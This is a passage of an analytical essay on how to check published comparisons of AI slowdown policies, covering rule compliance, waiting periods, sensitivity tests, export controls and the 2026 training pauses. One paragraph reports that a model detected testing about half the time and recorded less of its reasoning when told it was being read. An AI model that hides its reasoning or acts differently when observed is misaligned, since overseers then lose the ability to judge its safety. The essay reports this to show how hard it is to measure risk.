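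Some supporters of pacing also accept that the lead limits it. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, so he wants to keep their lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. She thinks that without one, fear of China would justify postponing any slowdown indefinitely, whatever the benchmarks show.

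The case for racing also weakens as full-speed development becomes more dangerous. With Gan's usual inputs, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent if the leader develops at full speed and 80 per cent if the two countries race, so the leader would most likely not survive to use its lead. If the first probability is 25 per cent instead, the second falls to 28 per cent, and a government that cares mainly about strategic control could reasonably choose to race.

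## Checking a comparison against evidence

Whether Gan's model favours racing or restraint depends largely on the probability of catastrophe at full speed, which he took from other people's judgments. Most published comparisons of AI policies depend on some input of this kind. A reader who doesn't know the input's true value can still learn a lot about a ranking, starting with whether the modelled policy resembles a rule that a government could pass.

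### From a rule to a parameter

"Compute growth falls by half" describes an outcome. A law aimed at that outcome achieves it only as far as the law applies to the relevant chips and companies obey it, and slower compute growth then matters only as far as compute drives progress. Suppose a rule is meant to halve compute growth. It covers 80 per cent of compute, companies comply for 60 per cent of what it covers, and compute supplies half of progress. Total growth then falls by

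0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12

In the running example, a 12 per cent cut in growth delays reaching the danger level by 5.4 months, while halving all growth would delay it by 39.9 months. An analyst who assumes that the law achieves its aim of halving growth therefore overstates the delay about sevenfold.

None of these factors is known in advance. The delay is 10.5 months with 90 per cent coverage, 80 per cent compliance and a compute share of 58 per cent, but 2.4 months with 70 per cent coverage, 40 per cent compliance and a compute share of 40 per cent. If algorithms slow down in step with compute, the delay from the original rule is 12.6 months. If the original rule takes a year to pass into law, the delay is only 3.8 months, because less growth remains to be slowed.

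The multiplication also assumes that the gaps in the rule are spread evenly, so that every leading developer slows by the same 12 per cent. If instead 48 per cent of compute grows at half its old rate and the other 52 per cent grows as before, the unrestricted part makes up more of the total every year, and total compute growth moves back towards its old rate. Even if a single developer could use all of this compute, the delay would be only 3.6 months. One developer at the frontier that the rule doesn't cover can eliminate the delay, and one that is two months behind limits it to two months.

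Research programmes also achieve less than planned. If half the money in the running example pays for work that turns out not to matter, the programme adds 5 units a year instead of 10, and the delay falls from 2.6 months to 1.4. If an analyst compares a leaky compute rule with a perfectly spent research budget, or the reverse, the result mostly reflects those unequal assumptions.

Rules about time are just as easy to misread. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. It is tempting to enter this as a delay of 60 to 90 days. But suppose that the newest permitted model does all the research, so that the speed of progress depends on the capability reached L years earlier:

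dC/dt = gC(t − L)

Once capability settles into steady growth at a new rate s, C(t − L) equals e^(−sL) times C(t), which gives

s = ge^(−sL)

With L at 60 days, the growth rate in the running example falls from 1.386 to 1.148 a year, and the example reaches the danger level about eight months later. The total delay is longer than 60 days because the 60-day delay applies to each improvement before it can contribute to the next. If AI contributed nothing to research, the same rule would cause no delay.

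Any realistic estimate therefore depends on how much of the research AI does. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of this proposal and of two steps Anthropic took voluntarily. He gives medians and stresses that the distributions around them are wide.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
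| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Six-week delay to one model's pretraining, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The six-week measure has a much smaller effect than the 14-day one, even though six weeks is three times as long as 14 days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the six-week measure's effect. His figures for the longest wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that improved its models in small enough steps might rarely have to wait.

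Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say both waits have a modest effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their results fit well with Lifland's, but both analyses used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

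### Sensitivity tests

A sensitivity test changes an uncertain input and recalculates the ranking. The table does this for two policies in the running example: a 30 per cent growth cut and research that adds 10 units a year. The last column gives the amount of research that would cause the same delay as the cut.

| Change to the running example | Delay from the growth cut | Delay from research | Ratio | Research that would match the cut |
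| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.1 months | 2.6 months | 6.5 | 131 units a year |
| Index doubles every 12 months | 34.2 months | 9.6 months | 3.5 | 65 units a year |
| Index doubles every 3.6 months | 10.3 months | 1.0 month | 10.5 | 218 units a year |
| Danger level of 1,000 | 25.6 months | 0.4 months | 60 | 2,572 units a year |
| Growth falls by 12% instead of 30% | 5.4 months | 2.6 months | 2.1 | 23 units a year |

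The growth cut produces the longer delay in every row, but the margin varies widely. When the doubling time doubles, the delay from the cut also doubles, while the delay from research nearly quadruples because it rises roughly with the square of the doubling time.

The ratio of 60 is partly an artefact of assuming that research adds ten units a year in both cases, which is a tenth of a danger level of 100 but only a hundredth of a danger level of 1,000. If research instead adds a tenth of the danger level each year in both cases, the ratio is 7. Before changing an input, an analyst has to decide what should stay fixed, and that decision can affect the result more than the change itself.

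The last column is probably the most useful, because a break-even value narrows the question from which policy is better to whether a research programme could more than double the danger level in its first year. Experts can argue about that narrower question.

Changing one input at a time can make a ranking look more robust than it is. No single change in the table comes close to reversing the order of the growth cut and research. With a 12-month doubling time and a 12 per cent cut in growth, the cut gains 10.9 months and research gains 9.6. But raising research from 10 to 12 units a year as well increases its gain to 11.2 months, which reverses the order.

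Modellers usually test combinations of inputs by running thousands of simulations with randomly drawn values. To compare two policies, they should apply each draw to both and count how often one does better than the other. The policies' ranges of delay can overlap widely even if one does better in every simulation, because a draw with slow growth lengthens both delays.

### Measured, disputed and assumed inputs

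| Status | Inputs |
| --- | --- |
| Measured | Growth in training compute and chip sales; time horizons on test tasks; the lag of Chinese models on benchmarks |
| Disputed | The speed of algorithmic progress; whether overall progress has accelerated; how strongly AI speeds up its own development; how much rivals gain by copying |
| Assumed | The danger level; the way hazard rises with capability; the productivity of safety research; compliance with rules that no government has passed |

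People can check the measured inputs, but even these have error bars and aren't always the quantities the model uses. For example, a time horizon measured on test tasks is a poor guide to performance on messy work.

Estimates of the disputed inputs can change quickly. IFP, Fist and Khan's think tank, noted that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent data showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In November, METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice the earlier rate. According to thezvi, an Anthropic model's documentation had given an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A policy comparison published in the summer could have used any of these figures in good faith.

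Some of this dispute comes from secrecy. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Companies now disclose little of this, and outsiders have a poor understanding of how data, algorithms and model size each contribute to progress. Fist and colleagues think companies could share industry-level figures without giving much away to rivals. If they did, several of the disputed inputs could be measured.

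More disclosure would help less with the assumed inputs. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, and a simple calculation shows why. If the hazard is constant at h a month, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n months is e^(−hn), which falls to 5 per cent when hn is about 3. A year without a catastrophe therefore rules out only hazards above 25 per cent a month, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Confirming that a company stays below 1 per cent a month would take 25 years without a catastrophe, and people would be exposed to the hazard throughout. Showing that a research programme had halved the hazard would require this kind of evidence from both before and after the programme.

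Researchers have to estimate the hazard from substitutes, such as how often a model misbehaves in tests, and these are getting harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours, in a podcast episode on ways to slow AI, reports that around half the time, GPT-6 Astra detected that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A drop in observed misbehaviour could mean that the hazard is lower, or only that the model is better at detecting when it is being tested or observed.

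Gan estimated the productivity of safety research by fitting it to forecasts, not by measuring it, so his figure is only as reliable as those forecasts, even if it is stated precisely.

### Export controls and the Chinese lag

Evidence from real events could replace some of these assumptions if it showed what a policy does. The longest-running example is the US controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. Chinese models have since trailed US models by about seven months on average. Anthropic attributes the democracies' lead in compute to American and allied innovation and to export controls. It competes with Chinese developers and so has an interest in that view, though the controls very likely had some effect on the supply of chips.

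The effect of the controls is the difference between the seven-month lag and the lag Chinese models would have had without them. Comparing the years before and after 2022 can't isolate that effect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the controls began and set off a worldwide rush of investment. China's six leading AI companies also earn, together, about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even in an open market.

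Other influences shorten the lag while the controls are in force. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, in addition to distillation and second-hand training data. The length of the lag is also uncertain, because Epoch AI dates models by their public release. US companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lag.

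The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold compute gap is worth 13 months, or a little over three months for each of its four doublings. If the controls caused one of those doublings, they added about three months to the lag before any copying, and if they caused three, they added almost ten. The observed lag is seven months in both cases, so it can't establish how much the controls added.

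Export controls are also an odd test of pacing because they restrict a follower, which can copy the leader to make up for scarce chips. A rule on US companies would restrict the leader, which has nobody to copy.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, and these decisions look more like the policies in the models. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests.

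An effect of this size would be almost impossible to see. At the usual 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, three weeks without any progress would set the company back 0.9 points, less than the one-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The pause stopped far less than all progress, because it applied only to a training run, not to the company's research as a whole.

The timing of the pause also makes its effect hard to measure. OpenAI paused because a model had turned out to be unusually capable. Companies that pause for this reason will tend to do so just after a burst of fast progress, so slower progress afterwards could be a return to normal rather than an effect of the pause. Economists have the same problem when they evaluate training schemes that people join after losing a job, because those people's incomes would have recovered somewhat without the scheme.

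The pause's effect on safety is also unclear. 80,000 Hours reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. The weeks may still have been useful, because better security has value even if the tests were inconclusive, but a modeller can't use this evidence to put a number on the benefit.

Anthropic's delay is better documented. Amodei announced in his essay of 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no safety or security incident caused the delay. This removes one source of bias, since the company wasn't reacting to a sudden jump in capability. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, on the forum LessWrong.

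According to The Straits Times, Anthropic moved staff to security work during the delay, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and held back the general release of new frontier models. An outside observer who saw slower progress in early 2027 couldn't tell which of these changes had caused it. The baseline is also unsettled. If the normal rate is 15 points a year and METR's range for the acceleration is right, six weeks of progress at Anthropic should add between 2.2 and 5.2 points. This uncertainty about what would have happened without a delay is larger than the 1.7 points that six weeks would add at the normal rate.

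Outsiders can't even confirm the schedule. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one. It accepts that there was a delay, because the company had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Financial markets do not clearly reveal the cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the shares.

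So far, the only results for the proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days are forecasts from models, and a model's forecast can't serve as evidence for the same model. Anthropic's 14-day version might produce evidence. The company could give each new AI model to randomly chosen research teams at once and to the rest two weeks later, then measure how much faster the first group worked. This would break the 14-day rule for some teams, but it would measure the parameter on which every estimate of a waiting period's effect depends. Without such a design, the delay, which Lifland estimates at two to four weeks over several years, will be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the pace of research.

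These events can still rule out extreme claims. Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of the frontier with a small fraction of the compute, so a model in which a compute shortage alone stops a follower is wrong. Companies have also slowed some of their work, though only for weeks, without an immediate commercial collapse.

### Can a model give any answer?

*Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, a 2013 paper by the economist Robert Pindyck, raises an objection that applies generally to policy models with many unmeasured inputs. It criticises integrated assessment models, which combine the climate and the economy to estimate the harm done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Pindyck argues that modellers choose some inputs more or less arbitrarily, that the equations for economic damage have almost no basis in theory or data, and that the models provide little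 information about a catastrophic outcome, which may matter most. He concludes that the models' precision gives a false impression of knowledge.

The discount rate, which sets how much less future harm counts than present harm, was one of his main examples. At 1 per cent a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $370 today, and at 3 per cent as $52. A modeller can justify either rate, and so can arrive at either a strict climate policy or a lax one. The productivity of safety research has a similar role in models of pacing, and there is even less evidence about it.

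In 2025, the blogger and physicist titotal made a related criticism of a model supporting *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI progress becomes extremely fast within a few years. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the last. Titotal argued that neither theory nor past data supported this curve well, and that other curves fitted the data about as well but gave very different dates.

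The running example shows how much such a curve decides in advance. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less, the doubling times add up to

6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 60 months

The index reaches any danger level within five years, however high the level is. It takes 2.5 years to reach a level of 100 and 4.4 years to reach one million. Titotal complained of the same insensitivity in the *AI 2027* model, where the current time horizon hardly affected the forecast. When the data barely affect a forecast, it depends mostly on the assumed curve.

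Replying for the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and paid a $500 bounty for them. But they denied that the criticism overturned the main conclusion, that AI could plausibly surpass human coders by 2027, and they still thought the model was better than the available alternatives. A year later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their group's method of forecasting automated coding from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation, and people disagree about the curve in ways that lead to vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, with company revenue as another possible guide.

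Using several kinds of data is a reasonable response to the problem, but doesn't remove it. Forecasts changed again after METR's November report. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but warns that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration can greatly shift forecast dates.

Climate modellers have defended their models mainly as a way to work out what follows from stated assumptions. Governments must choose a policy anyway, and an official who relies on intuition still makes assumptions about damage and discounting that nobody else can inspect. This is a good defence of building models but a weaker one of quoting their central estimates. Pindyck himself wanted simpler calculations based openly on expert judgment.

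The objection also affects some comparisons far more than others. If two policies cut growth by fractions c₁ and c₂, the ratio of their delays is

c₁(1 − c₂) / (c₂(1 − c₁))

The growth rate and the danger level cancel out of the ratio between the delays from two growth cuts. A 30 per cent cut gains 2.4 times as much delay as a 15 per cent cut whether the index doubles every three months or every three years. An analyst who gets both dates badly wrong can still get this ratio right, as long as growth is exponential. The growth rate and the danger level don't cancel when a growth cut is compared with safety research, because research has a free parameter of its own. A modeller can make either policy look better by setting that parameter somewhere between 10 and 200 units a year.

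Fist and colleagues respond to the same uncertainty by looking for measures that have small downsides or clear benefits even if automated AI research turns out to be harmless. They don't rank slowdowns. This approach works well for disclosure rules and monitoring technology, but it can't show whether to accept a slowdown with large downsides, because the benefits of that slowdown depend on the unmeasured risk.

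### Questions for a published comparison

- Which rule would produce the modelled change, whom would it cover, and how many of them would comply?
- Could a developer outside the rule reach the danger level first?
- Does the comparison give every policy the same cost, and count that cost over the same period?
- Which inputs did someone measure, and which did the modeller choose or fit to other people's forecasts?
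- How far would the least certain input have to move before the ranking reversed?
- Does the ranking survive a different growth curve that fits the past equally well?
- What could happen in the next year that would count against the model?
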